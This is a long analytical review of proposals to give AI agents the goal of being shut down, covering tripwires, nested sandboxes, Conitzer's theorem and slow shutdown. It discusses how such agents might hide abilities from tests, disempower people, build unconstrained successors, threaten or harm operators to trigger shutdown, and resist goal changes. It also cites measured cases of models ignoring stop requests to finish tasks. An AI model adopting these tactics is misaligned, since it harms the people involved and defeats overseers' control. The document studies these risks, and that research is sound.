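When people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, they tend to favour the clip that ends in a promising position. The usual learning method treats this preference as evidence that the agent earned more reward during the clip. Designers who used human judgments to teach an agent to seek shutdown could therefore unintentionally reward it for approaching the shutdown button.

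Goldstein and Robinson's own scheme avoids the problem as long as only pressing the button earns a reward. Designers could also reward progress with a known method that leaves the agent's preferences among policies unchanged, or penalize each step by more than the reward for being near the button.

These predictions remain untested, because nobody appears to have trained an agent to have shutdown as its only final goal. Goldstein and Robinson offer a proposal, and Conitzer offers an informal theorem with strong assumptions. Slime Mold Time Mold points to game-playing agents that killed themselves without anyone intending it. Murphy's program, which paused Tetris, also died on purpose in Bubble Bobble, but it did so to return to its starting point. Simulated creatures in another program suffocated themselves because doing so gave them energy, so in both cases dying was a means to something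 else.

Thorstad describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained in small grid worlds with buttons that changed the length of a run. The training was meant to make the agents neutral about length, but a similar grid world would be enough for a first test of the shutdown goal. Researchers could reward an agent for pressing a working shutdown button, then offer it a choice between a disconnected button and a different switch that turns the agent off.

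### Why success should be the end of it

Goldstein and Robinson's other argument assumes that the agent does have the right goal. An agent with a harmless goal can still become dangerous by trying too hard to make sure it achieves that goal, which they call entrenchment.

Their example is an agent told to make at least a thousand paperclips. After making them, it is never completely certain that it has succeeded, so it makes a million to be safe. Even at 99.999% confidence, it can gain a little expected utility by checking again or making more. Extra paperclips never count against it, so it keeps using resources until it is competing with people for them. Asking for exactly a thousand would stop the overproduction, but the agent might still count them forever.

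Goldstein and Robinson argue that a shutdown goal is different:

1. An agent that has reached its goal can go on making sure of it only if it can still act.
2. An agent that has shut down can't act.
3. Any entrenchment by a shutdown-seeking agent must therefore come before it succeeds in shutting down.
4. Before then, an agent is more likely to succeed by making a reasonable attempt at once than by first taking power from the people who might interfere.
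5. A shutdown-seeking agent is therefore unlikely to entrench.

They add that such an agent has less to be unsure about. An agent can falsely believe that it has made a thousand paperclips, but if shutdown means no longer existing, it can't falsely believe that it has shut down, since it has to exist to believe anything. They borrow this point from Descartes.

The argument works best for an agent that wants only to be shut down and doesn't care what happens next. If it has a reliable shutdown button, it has almost nothing to secure. The argument is less convincing for an agent that wants to stay off. Goldstein and Robinson worry more about agents that seek temporary shutdown, as does Slime Mold Time Mold, which imagines an agent that kills everyone to make sure nobody disturbs its sleep. An agent that wants to die has no need to do this.

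But whether a shutdown is permanent depends on what people do afterwards. Several replies to the 2023 draft raised the possibility that someone would restart the system, and this possibility gives the system a reason to disempower people before it shuts down. An agent that wants never to run again is in much the same position as the agent with the paperclips, because it can always make success a little more likely by taking another precaution. Descartes' point doesn't help, because the agent can know that it is running now without knowing whether someone will restart it later.

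Giving the agent the goal of being off just once avoids this problem but creates another. If someone restarts the agent, it has already achieved its only goal and has no reason to shut down again.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that preparing for shutdown by disempowering people is risky, because people may fight back and block the shutdown. Suppose an agent that presses its button now has a 98% chance of staying off for good. If it first tries to disempower everyone who could restart it, it has a 60% chance of succeeding, which would guarantee permanent shutdown. If it fails, people keep it running forever. The agent does better to press the button now. But if its chance of disempowering people were 99%, it would do better to try that first. The reply therefore holds for weaker agents but fails for the most capable ones, which could do the most harm.

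They also suggest that people who notice such an attempt can let the system shut down. This would limit the damage if people noticed in time, but weaken the deterrent. With the original 60% chance of success, and a 98% chance of staying off even after a failed attempt, the agent's total chance of staying off is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.992. It now does better to try, because even a failed attempt will almost certainly lead to shutdown.

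The argument also assumes that efforts to secure the goal end when the agent stops acting. Conitzer points out that before it shuts down, a system could create other powerful AI systems to make sure the shutdown really happened. It could also delay its shutdown while it changed the world to suit its main plan and its backups. Conitzer would therefore make the goal to shut down quickly and with little effect on the world, though these requirements are difficult to specify precisely. Adding them gives up some of the simplicity that made shutdown attractive as a goal.

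### Copies

An agent that wants to shut itself down needs some notion of what counts as itself, and Goldstein and Robinson describe several ways that notion could be wrong. An agent might believe that it dies whenever it changes or splits in two, and so count itself as shut down while its successors keep running. The most dangerous belief they consider is that the agent is identical with all its copies and with similar systems. An agent that believed this might try to destroy the whole world to be sure of shutting down all of itself.

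Gwern's objections show how hard it is to define what counts as the agent when the agent is a language model. A program may call the same model many times, on machines that belong to several companies. Other people may have compressed the model, trained it further or averaged it with another model. If only exact duplicates count, the original can meet its goal while every altered version keeps running. If all the versions count, the original has a reason to try to shut down systems that people are still using. Goldstein answered that an agent with human-level general intelligence would have some representation of itself, and that designers could perhaps use that representation to define shutdown. This doesn't settle which representation the agent would have, or whether it would be safe to use.

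Slime Mold Time Mold is less worried about copies, arguing that a system that wants to die won't want to make any, and that any it does make will want to die too. That seems right for exact copies, since each would want its own shutdown. But exact copies would also be poor guards against a restart, because they wouldn't want to stay on. An agent that wanted a guard would do better to build one with a different goal.

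Even an agent that cares only about its own shutdown might help other systems shut down. Conitzer's example uses evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action that would be the best evidence that it will get what it wants. If similar systems probably reason alike, then an agent that helps them shut down gains evidence that they will help it. It may therefore act in the world to help them before it shuts down. Conitzer suggests changing the goal to shutting down without help from other AIs, which might be enough to prevent this.

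### Successors without the goal

A shutdown-seeking agent may have good reason to build agents that don't seek shutdown. Suppose people promise to switch it off once it has produced enough paperclips. The quickest way to make them may be to build specialized agents that run parts of the factory, and those agents don't need a shutdown goal.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that the agent would face the same problem as human designers, because an agent it built might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one dangerously. The original agent would want the agents it built to be safe, and since shutdown is a safe goal for any task, it might well give them that goal.

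The reply works only while a badly behaved creation could interfere with the agent's own shutdown. After that, the agent has no reason to care what its creations do, because, as Gwern objected, its goal concerns its own shutdown and not that of other agents. Another reply to the draft described a system that earns its shutdown by building an assistant for safety research. The system only has to control the assistant until people accept the work and let the system shut down. The assistant then starts trying to escape. Gwern added that versions without the shutdown goal would tend to outlast those with it, even if nobody deliberately selected them.

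Soares and colleagues required that any agents a system builds also obey shutdown commands. Designers could add a similar condition to the shutdown goal, but they would then have to define which agents count as the system's creations and what the system must do for people before it shuts down.

### Removing the goal

Goldstein and Robinson accept that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to take its goal away, since without the goal it would be less likely to shut down. They argue the agent doesn't need to be corrigible to be safe, because it will still let people turn it off.

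That is a reasonable answer if people only want the agent to stop. If they want to correct a mistake in its goal, they can shut it down first and change it while it is off and can't resist. But an agent that wants to stay off for good may foresee the restart, which would give it another reason to take precautions before it shuts down. An agent that values the button itself may never shut down if it can disconnect the button first.

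Goldstein and Robinson also name two failures that the proposal does little to prevent. A dangerous system might pretend to have the intended goal during testing so that people release it. An agent with this goal might also lose it, either spontaneously or by deliberately changing its own goals.

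## Tripwires that the agent wants to set off

If an agent can reach its shutdown button only by using a dangerous ability, people learn that it has that ability when it presses the button. Goldstein and Robinson think this may be the biggest advantage of a shutdown goal. An agent with such a goal wants to set off the tripwire, whereas tripwire designers normally assume that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would rather not.

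### What an ordinary tripwire has to detect

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses tripwires as one way to limit what an AI can do. A summary of the chapter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists three types. Behavioural tripwires monitor the system for attempts to escape confinement. Ability tripwires test the system regularly and shut it down if it shows new abilities, improves unusually fast or comes close to a set threshold. Content tripwires monitor its internal processing for signs such as changes in how it represents its final goals.

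Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 13*, adds that people run these tests without the system's knowledge. The secrecy matters because a system that wants to keep running has a reason to do badly on a test it knows about. If the threshold is 70 and the system could score 80, it does best to score 69. Bostrom thought tripwires could be useful during development, alongside other methods, but he worried that an advanced AI might get around one in a way nobody had anticipated, and that developers might weaken tripwires that kept interrupting their work.

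Martin and colleagues suggested in 2016 that an agent that seeks its own death would avoid the first of these problems. Other tripwires need an explicit condition that the agent must not violate, and it seems doubtful that any such condition would hold against a sufficiently intelligent agent. An agent that wants to die will destroy itself once it is competent enough, so nobody has to specify, check or enforce a condition.

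This could be called a self-triggered tripwire. It needs no separate detector, because the shutdown is the signal. The agent also has no reason to hide its ability, since using it gets the agent what it wants. Conitzer calls such an agent an "eager" participant in the tripwire. Goldstein and Robinson add that people would not have to spend resources directly monitoring systems already in use.

Designers still have to specify a condition in the sense that they must decide which abilities are dangerous, but they no longer have to catch the agent using them. To make the agent stop at a particular level of ability, they must guard its off switch with a barrier of matching difficulty. Without a barrier, even a weak agent would stop immediately, and with a perfect one, no agent would ever stop.

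Without a detector, a test in which nothing happens is also hard to interpret, because the agent may be unable to reach the button or may not want to. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a system can reach its button, and are 90% sure that it would press the button if it could. If it doesn't press, the probability that it can reach the button falls to 2.4%. If they are only 50% sure that it would press, the probability falls only to 11%. A system that secretly wants to keep running has just as much reason to hide what it can do as before, so designers would still need ordinary tripwires.

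### Spending the ability on shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson's argument that a dangerous ability would do no harm can be set out in four steps:

1. The agent's only final goal is to be shut down.
2. Designers arrange its surroundings so that an agent with the dangerous ability can use it to shut itself down.
3. An agent that can achieve its only goal immediately has no reason to use the ability for anything else first.
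4. An agent that acquires the ability will therefore shut itself down before it harms anyone.

One example is a robot in a locked room, with a clearly marked shutdown button on the other side of the door. If the robot escapes, it finds the button and presses it. In another example, designers give an agent the goal of shutting down but order it not to, so it can shut down only if it learns to disobey. Something besides the order must make the agent obey, because an agent that wants only to shut down has no reason of its own to follow an order not to.

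The third step holds only if shutting down is the easiest use of the ability. Slime Mold Time Mold says the scheme works only if the agent finds its task easier than shutting itself down, and shutting itself down easier than killing people. If harming people is the easier way to get shut down, the agent has a reason to harm them.

One objection to the second step is that it gives the agent a reason to acquire the very ability its designers fear. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the agent would use the ability only to shut down, and that other agents would want it just as much, since dangerous abilities help with most goals. The second claim is doubtful, because hacking is one of many useful means to most goals, but it may be the only direct route to shutdown for an agent whose shutdown button is locked away. Goldstein and Robinson also recommend making the requested work the easiest path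 to shutdown, so that only a large leap in ability would let the agent skip it. This seems a better answer, because an agent far from making that leap gains little by trying.

Their 2023 draft suggested a different goal, "shut down if you can", which they interpreted as "either do not develop the dangerous ability, or shut down". An agent with this goal achieves it by never developing the ability, so it has no reason to seek it. But the agent also has no reason to work for people in exchange for being shut down, so the designers would have to give it a second goal to get any work out of it.

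### Problems of the right difficulty

Eric Zhang's *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* is largely about how hard it should be for an agent to shut itself down. Zhang's agent wants to do the task people give it, but wants to shut down more. People normally decide when it stops, but it can also stop itself by solving a "tripwire problem". This problem should be hard enough that the agent ordinarily concentrates on its task, but easy enough that the agent would solve it long before it could do anything disastrous. Zhang would err on the side of making the problem too easy, because people can always switch the system on again, though they should think hard before restarting one that has set off its tripwire.

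Zhang describes three types of tripwire problem. The first is general and limits how capable a system can become before it stops. The second lies slightly outside the field the system is supposed to think about, and catches a system whose thinking has begun to stray. The third is visible only to a system with situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in. This third type gives a system no reason to become more aware, because it can't want to solve a problem it can't see. The second type does give a system a reason to stray, which Zhang concedes may be difficult to avoid.

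There may be no problem of the right difficulty, because every candidate might be either so easy that any useful system could solve it or so hard that only a system already beyond control could. Zhang also accepted the moral objection, raised in the replies, that making the system want not to exist could cause it to suffer if it has experiences.

A critic in the replies described a simpler version as a "fire alarm", but doubted that even this would work. Developers would train a series of increasingly capable systems whose only goal is to shut down. If one succeeded, the developers would know that systems above that level were too dangerous to build until they could make them safe. The test systems would do no useful work, so nobody would have to bargain with them or give them a second goal. Zhang agreed that this was a better idea and required fewer assumptions.

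### Two barriers with a switch between them

Conitzer develops the idea furthest, with a "shutdown safety valve" named after the valve that opens when pressure reaches a certain level. The agent's primary goal is shutdown, and its secondary goal is to help people through a restricted channel, such as text messages.

The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, computing environments that isolate a program from everything else. The designers deliberately make the inner sandbox weak, just strong enough that they would start to worry if the agent got out. The off switch lies between the inner sandbox and the outer one. It is simple, fast and reliable, and the designers tell the agent about it. They make the outer sandbox as difficult and slow to get through as possible.

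An agent that can't get through the inner barrier works on its secondary goal. An agent that can get through finds the switch immediately, while a much harder outer barrier still separates it from the rest of the world. The designers might also tell the agent that using this switch, rather than breaking through the outer barrier, is the preferred way to shut down.

The inner barrier has to open for every ability that would worry the designers, so it may need several openings. If they worry that the agent could manipulate people, they could give it puzzles about what people believe and want, and open the barrier when it solves them. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating the people who talk to the agent.

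The communication channel is the weak point. An agent has to communicate to be useful, and it might influence people through its messages without leaving the inner sandbox. Conitzer answers that the inner barrier would then be too strong, since an agent that can manipulate people should already have had an easy way to reach the switch. This answer is consistent, but it requires designers to judge correctly how hard manipulation is for a system they don't yet understand.

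### The theorem

Conitzer also asks what would have to be true for the design to guarantee safety. The argument represents a system by a list of scores, one for each relevant ability. A list is dangerous if it would let the system break through the outer barrier, manipulate people, release more AI systems into the world or do anything else dangerous. For every dangerous list *c*, Conitzer assumes that there is another list *a*, with a lower score for every ability, such that:

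1. A system with the scores in *a*, or any higher scores, can get through the inner barrier.
2. People will at some point try out a system with scores *b*, which lie between *a* and *c*, and will finish evaluating it before they try more powerful ones.
3. The system with scores *b* will immediately get through the inner barrier and press the button.
4. People will then immediately stop creating stronger systems.

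The conclusion is that nobody will ever create a dangerous system. To prove it, suppose someone creates one with scores *c*. People must already have tested a system with scores *b*, which are higher than *a*, so that system could get through the inner barrier, and it did so and pressed the button. People then stopped creating systems stronger than that one. A system with scores *c* is stronger, so nobody created it, which contradicts the supposition.

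The proof is short, and its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and presents the theorem mainly to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof. The proof doesn't use the secondary goal, so it would apply equally to the fire alarm, whose systems do no work.

### An opening for every danger

The first assumption requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability, as well as dangerous combinations of abilities. Suppose a system that scores 80 out of 100 for persuasion and 30 for programming is dangerous, and the inner barrier opens for any system that scores at least 50 and 20. A system that scores 60 and 25 would get through and give people a warning.

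Now suppose that a system with 80 for persuasion and only 10 for programming is also dangerous. Its programming is too weak to get it through the barrier, and no system with lower scores can get through either. Designers would need another opening that requires less programming. With dozens of abilities there are far more combinations to check, and nobody may have thought to measure some of the relevant abilities.

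A tripwire with gaps could still help. If designers overlook one dangerous ability, a system may happen to develop a different one first, use it to get through the barrier, and shut down. Conitzer gives this as a reason to use the design even when the theorem doesn't apply, but acknowledges that it depends on luck.

### Getting a warning in time

The second assumption rules out large jumps in ability. In the example, developers who go straight from a system with 45 and 15 to one with 80 and 30 never test anything in between. Small steps would help, which is why Zhang proposes increasing capabilities gradually.

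Small steps don't guarantee a warning if abilities improve unevenly. A developer might replace a system that scores 45 for persuasion and 40 for programming with one that scores 80 and 30. The older system's persuasion was too weak to open the barrier, and the newer system is already dangerous. People can also make a system more capable after its evaluation by giving it better tools or more computing time, and the result may be untested.

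The evaluation must also last long enough for the agent to reach the switch. A one-week test shows little if the agent needs a month to get through the inner barrier.

### Pressing the button without delay

The third assumption requires the agent to have the right goal and to act on it at once. Training may fail to give it that goal. Conitzer suggests that the assumption could also fail if the agent came to value its own survival or learning about the world as ends in themselves, or if it suspected that the arrangement was a simulation and behaved differently.

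The secondary goal gives the agent another reason to delay. *ShutdownMod* provides some evidence of how current models weigh unfinished work against a request to stop. The models explicitly put the task first in 12% of their failures to comply on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in 25.8% of their failures in recorded sessions with developers. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, the model Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, and it decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

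On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks carried out by typing commands, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 11.7% of the time, while four of the seven models failed at most 1.1% of the time. None of the models had shutdown as a goal, so these figures don't predict how often Conitzer's agent would delay. But they show that unfinished work can lead a model to disobey an instruction to stop, even when it accepts the instruction as genuine.

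The tripwire can be useful even if the assumption sometimes fails. If developers test three systems that could reach the switch, and each has a 90% chance of pressing it, the chance that none does is one in a thousand. But this calculation treats the failures as independent, and developers will probably train all three systems similarly. If there is a 5% chance that their method gives every system the wrong goal, the chance of getting no warning can't fall below 5%, however many systems they test.

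### After the shutdown

Many other proposals aim for an AI that lets people shut it down. Conitzer points out that people then have to judge correctly when to do so, and may be tempted to keep the system running because it is useful. With a self-triggered tripwire, people don't have to decide when to shut the system down. They still have to decide whether to build the next one, and may be tempted to go ahead for much the same reason.

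Goldstein and Robinson would treat an early shutdown as a safe failure. If the agent stops before it has done what people want, its designers learn that its surroundings need improving, and they can try again. Conitzer accepts this only if people study what happened before trying again and learn something that justifies it. If they immediately restart the system behind a stronger inner barrier, the failsafe was pointless.

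Suppose the barrier starts at a score of 50, the danger begins at 80, and developers raise the barrier by 10 after each shutdown. The third increase removes the margin of safety. The developers don't know that the danger begins at 80, so the third increase may look no riskier to them than the first. Even if they find a good explanation for each shutdown, Conitzer thinks they will probably eventually encounter a dangerous ability they didn't anticipate. The same problem affects any method that relies on people to heed a warning, including Bostrom's tripwires.

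The fourth assumption also has to cover everyone who could build a stronger system. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 13*, a political scientist objected to how often people wrote about what "we" should do, because politics always includes "them". If one company stops after a shutdown and its competitor doesn't, the theorem no longer rules out a dangerous system.

### Wasted effort and sudden loss

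Because the full guarantee requires so much, Conitzer also considers the weaker claim that adding the tripwire to other safety methods can help and never makes anything less safe. This can't be proved in general, because a system that turned out more powerful than intended might have done a great deal of good if it had kept running. The claim therefore needs the further assumption that people want to shut down any system whose abilities make them uncomfortable. Even then it is open to doubt, because an agent that previously had no interest in being shut down now has that goal and may pursue it by methods its designers didn't intend.

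The tripwire also makes the agent somewhat less useful, because even an agent that gives up sensibly spends a short time looking for a way to reach the switch. Conitzer expects companies to want agents that make good decisions of this kind anyway, for example when handling customers' purchases. But a company might still leave out the tripwire to save even that short time.

Goldstein and Robinson suggest that developers could use shutdown-seeking systems to check their development process, then build systems with other goals for actual use. This avoids the loss of usefulness, but the systems in use no longer have the tripwire. Because their goals also differ from those of the systems tested, the earlier tests are weaker evidence of how they will behave.

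A tripwire that the system rarely manages to set off creates a different danger. Conitzer imagines a powerful system that keeps failing to shut itself down and meanwhile helps people with so many things that they come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. Then one day it succeeds. This can happen even if success on any given day is very unlikely. With a chance of one in a thousand each day, the system has a 63% chance of shutting itself down within a thousand days.

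Conitzer therefore recommends barriers that an agent gets through either right away or not at all. People would then find out during testing, before they depend on the system, whether it can reach the switch. If a system did stop unexpectedly, they could try going back to a slightly less capable version. But that might fail if a change in the world, such as a widely publicized discovery, had let the system get through, because the older version might be able to use the discovery too.

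## Causing trouble in order to trigger the response

An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button may still be able to make people press it. Soares and colleagues raised this danger right after their theorem about setting the value of shutdown too high, and it remains the main objection to building agents that want to stop. The argument has three premises:

1. People press the button when the agent does harm, or when they think it is about to.
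2. The agent wants the button pressed and can't press it itself.
3. Doing harm would bring the press sooner, or more reliably, than anything else the agent could do.

The agent therefore has a reason to do harm, even if it bears no one ill will. The harm is only a way to get the button pressed, and the agent would use an easier way if it found one.

People have a shutdown button to stop a system that behaves badly, so they can hardly give up pressing it in response to harm. An agent that works in exchange for shutdown must also be unable to press the button whenever it likes, or it would never do the work. But whether causing harm is the agent's best way to get the button pressed depends on the task and on how people respond.

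The agent might use deception instead of causing harm, if it can convince people that something terrible is about to happen. Soares and colleagues note that not every action that makes a button press more likely is manipulative. For example, an agent might truthfully report a dangerous fault in itself. An agent that wants the button pressed has a reason to make such reports, which people would welcome. But it has the same reason to invent faults, so its reports are weaker evidence than they seem.

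### How much harm, and for which tasks

One reply to the 2023 draft of the shutdown-seeking proposal sharpened the objection by comparing two ways the agent could get shut down, causing harm and finishing its work. If the work is small and easy, finishing it may be quicker. But people most want advanced AI for very hard tasks, such as research on AI safety, and it is far easier to fail catastrophically at those than to succeed. The agent therefore has the strongest incentive to cause harm when it is doing the most valuable work.

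The same reply compared the agent to a person who provokes the police into shooting them. It argued that the agent would have a reason to cause great harm, since more harm makes shutdown more likely, though the agent might spare enough people to shut it down. Another reply said that killing thousands of people would certainly lead to shutdown.

These replies overstate the case a little. A large attack takes longer to prepare than a small one and is more likely to fail, so the agent has no reason to do more harm than it needs to. If its operators would shut it down after one abusive message, it needs to send only that message, but if they put up with everything short of a disaster, it has a reason to cause one. Tolerant operators are therefore in more danger than nervous ones, and an agent that people have come to depend on will probably have tolerant operators.

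An agent might be able to trigger the response just by threatening to cause trouble. One defender of the proposal thought that threats were no more of a problem for this goal than for any other goal that depends on what people do. An agent that wants to make staples could also threaten to blow up a building unless someone paid for a staple factory.

The critic answered that the staple-making agent takes a risk when it makes a threat, because people will try to switch it off, and then it can't make staples. Switching off a shutdown-seeking agent gives it what it demanded. People also have more reason to give in to a shutdown-seeking agent, because it can't carry out its threat once it is off, whereas people who pay for the staple-making agent's factory have to trust it not to carry out its threat anyway. Both points seem right, and together they mean that a shutdown-seeking agent risks less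 by making threats and succeeds with them more often.

The defender advised complying at once with any plausible threat from such an agent, so that it would have no need to carry the threat out. But if a threat on the first day always works, the agent will prefer making one to doing any task that takes longer than a day, and people will get no work from it. If people didn't find its threats plausible, the agent would still have a reason to prove that it meant them.

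### Unsafe or not useful

Goldstein and Robinson recognize this trade-off and state the objection as a dilemma. The agent isn't safe if it hurts people to get itself shut down, and it isn't useful if it keeps manipulating people into shutting it down.

In their 2023 draft, Goldstein and Robinson argued that an agent that succeeded in manipulating people would simply be shut down, with no significant harm to anyone. This leaves out what the agent might do to get itself shut down. In the published paper, they accept that an agent might behave in the most annoying or dangerous ways it could find, and that one able to hack might use that ability to frighten people into pressing the shutdown button. They now treat manipulation as one case of the broader problem of designing the agent's environment so that honest work is its best option.

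They expect designers to get better at this through failure. In their example, people want an agent to produce cute pictures of animals, and it produces disturbing ones so that they will turn it off. The people turn it off, then start a new version that gets less reward for disturbing pictures than for cute ones. Replies to *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* made a similar argument when someone asked whether the agent would just bully its operators. One reply said that only a system that understood its own situation could try that, and that detecting such understanding was part of the purpose. Another called bullying a relatively benign way to fail, but added that people might simply retry until the system failed in some other way, or that the first failure might be catastrophic.

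The pictures of unpleasant animals make a persuasive example because the harm is small and everyone can see it. Designers can reasonably begin with agents that have access to very little. But the easiest way to cause trouble depends on an agent's tools, so stopping one agent from drawing these pictures tells a designer little about another that manages a hospital's records, where even the first failure could do serious harm.

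Goldstein and Robinson also argue that the objection would be decisive only if someone showed that designers can't create suitable surroundings, and they doubt anyone could easily show this. This puts the burden of proof in an odd place. People could have good reason not to use a safety method even if it might work, and anyone relying on this one needs some reason to think that designers will get the surroundings right before a serious failure.

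### Slow shutdown

The paper's most specific suggestion is a "slow shutdown". When the agent misbehaves, people reduce its computing power until it is almost off, leaving too little for it to manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown. They finish shutting it down later. An agent that expects this may judge that doing its work is the better way to get what it wants.

Whether promising an agent shutdown in return for honest work prevents harm depends on how much the agent minds waiting and how likely each option is to lead to shutdown. Suppose the agent values an immediate shutdown at 1, and each day of waiting multiplies that value by 0.99. Honest work takes 10 days and leads to shutdown with probability 0.9, since people may reject the work or break their promise. Causing harm leads to shutdown after one day with probability 0.95. Honest work is then worth 0.9 × 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about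 0.81, and causing harm is worth 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, so the agent causes harm.

If people wait 14 days after the harm before they finish the shutdown, harm is worth 0.817 and honest work 0.814, so harm is still slightly better. At 15 days the value of harm falls to 0.809 and the agent does its work. Nine of those days cancel the time that harm would have saved. The others make up for its higher chance of success. In general, the delay must be longer than

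*t* + ln(*q*/*p*) / ln(1/γ),

where *t* is the number of days harm saves, *q* is the chance of shutdown after harm, *p* is the chance after honest work, and γ is the share of its value that shutdown keeps for each day of waiting.

A more patient agent needs a much longer delay:

| Value kept per day of waiting | Honest work | Harm, no delay | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 15 days |
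| 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 64 days |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 550 days |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | no delay is long enough |

Longer tasks also require longer delays. If the honest work took a year instead of 10 days, the delay would have to be 370 days even for the impatient agent in the top row. Slow shutdown therefore works best on impatient agents with short tasks, and people would be unlikely to choose an impatient agent for a long research project.

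Keeping promises does more good than waiting. If people raised the chance of shutdown after honest work from 0.9 to 0.96, the delay in the top row would fall from 15 days to 8, and the agents in the other rows would need no delay. Once honest work is the more reliable way to get shut down, a more patient agent has more reason to choose it.

### What the delay costs

The obvious drawback is that the agent stays on for another two weeks after doing harm. Cutting its computing power limits what it can do next but doesn't affect anything it has already started, such as a program running on someone else's machine. If designers have defined shutdown as computing power below a threshold, they also have to keep the reduced level from falling below it. Otherwise, the agent achieves its goal on the first day.

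People also have to stick to the delay when they would rather not. An agent that foresees the delay can choose a kind of harm that continues until the agent is completely off, which gives people a strong reason to finish shutting it down immediately. If the agent expects them to do so half the time, the delay in the original example would have to be 32 days instead of 15. If it expects them to do so more than about 87% of the time, no delay is long enough, because the agent values the chance of a quick shutdown more than honest work.

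Complying with threats protects people from harm but gives up the agent's work, whereas slow shutdown keeps the agent working but requires people to hold out while harm continues. A company could comply with some threats and delay after others, but the agent would then have a reason to work out which threats the company would comply with.

A delay also deters only the trouble that people recognize as deliberate. Like penalties for manipulation, it gives the agent a reason to find ways to cause trouble that people will mistake for an accident.

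### A harmless way out

Designers could instead give the agent a way to shut itself down that is easier than causing harm. In one of Goldstein and Robinson's examples, people who worry about an agent getting onto the internet put the instructions for shutting it down on a website. If the agent gets online, it finds the instructions and uses them.

Conitzer describes a web page that shuts the agent down, or lets it reach its off switch, as soon as anyone visits. This could cover manipulation as well as internet access, because an agent that can't get online but can influence people only has to persuade one of them to open the page. Conitzer suggests that any agent with a dangerous ability to manipulate people could surely do this, but warns that designers may get some of these judgments wrong. Tricking someone into opening a web page is still manipulation, but it is much better than frightening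 them into pressing a button.

The self-triggered tripwire works for harm that requires an unusual ability, such as hacking. But much harm requires only the access an agent needs for its ordinary work. An agent that manages a company's files can delete them, and one that answers customers can insult them. Designers can't prevent this by offering a way out that only dangerous agents can use, because every agent in the job is able to do the damage. If the way out is easy enough for all of them, they will all take it instead of doing their work.

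An agent that regularly provokes its users into turning it off is less useful to them. Goldstein and Robinson call the usefulness that people give up for safety a "safety tax", and they worry that if it is high, some companies will build dangerous systems without the safety method. They propose keeping such agents in the laboratory for testing, which avoids most of the loss of usefulness because testers don't depend on the agent's work.

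That deals well with the complaint that the agents aren't useful, but the agents have the same reason to do harm in the laboratory as anywhere else. Their limited access protects the testers, as does the testers' readiness to press the button. A low threshold for pressing it helps because an agent then needs to do only a little harm to reach it.

### Buttons that people press for good work

Another way to remove the reward for harm is to have people press a button when the agent does well. Steven Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) examines this plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Engineers connect the system's reward to a physical button. After they press it a few times, the system wants them to press it again, much as someone who has tried an addictive drug wants more. The engineers then offer to press it in return for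 work.

In Byrnes's example, the owner gives the AGI $100,000 and promises to press the button if it turns the money into $1 billion. Before pressing, the owner will withdraw the money and wait a year, so that accountants, lawyers and the police have time to discover anything illegal or underhand. Byrnes thinks people could get a huge amount of useful work this way until the AGI was able to manipulate them or seize the button. He calls it a terrible plan because the AGI would eventually be able to do so.

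This system gains nothing from simple destruction, which is an improvement on an agent that wants to be shut down. But it still has incentives to hide bad results and coerce the person who controls the button. Byrnes mentions brainwashing the owner and kidnapping the owner's children. The system also has no natural stopping point, because it wants more presses after the first, whereas a shutdown-seeking agent is off once it succeeds. It therefore has a reason to disempower anyone who might destroy the button or turn the system off.

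Byrnes's year of waiting resembles slow shutdown, but it requires a patient agent, whereas slow shutdown requires an impatient one unless people can make honest work the more reliable route to shutdown. An agent that discounts a reward by 1% for each day of delay would value a reward a year away at about 2.6% of an immediate one, so it would have little reason to work for it. To inspect a shutdown-seeking agent's work for a year before switching it off, people would also have to make the agent wait more than a year for shutdown after it misbehaves.

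Byrnes quotes an earlier scheme from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that relies on the AI being impatient. People give the AI a stream of secret number sequences that serve as reward tokens, and they can destroy the tokens if it tries to steal them. The next token is worth 99% of all the value the AI could still get, the one after it 99% of the rest, and so on. Bostrom supposes that misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating less than 1%. If the AI cooperates throughout, it can expect at least 99% of the possible value. If it misbehaves, it can expect at most 0.98 × 99% from the next token, plus the remaining 1% if its plan secures every later token. That total is just over 98%, so the AI cooperates however good its long-term plan is.

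The result depends on cooperation being the safer way to get the next token. Bostrom worried that it might not be, because the people in charge could change their minds, raise their standards, fail to notice that the AI had done its part, or become unable to deliver the reward. For the same reasons, honest work might bring shutdown with a probability of only 0.9. Byrnes recommends that people build a record of pressing the button whenever they said they would, and the same advice would suit people who promise shutdown.

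Goldstein and Robinson suggest that shutdown-seeking systems that people have already checked could help design the surroundings for new ones. Byrnes considers a similar idea, asking an AGI for a better safety plan in return for a button press, and objects that the AGI might produce a plan that convinces people but doesn't work. A shutdown-seeking adviser would have the same incentive if people switched it off as soon as they approved its design.

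### A reward that changes when the tripwire fires

*Reward Fuse*, a short forum post, sketches a way to use an agent's rewards to make it want to shut down if it goes wrong. The agent normally earns rewards for its work, but if a tripwire confirms that it has gone wrong, the rewards change so that shutting down earns more than anything else. The agent would then choose to shut down, whereas it might resist a switch that people forced on it. The post does not address how to detect that an agent has gone wrong or how to protect the tripwire.

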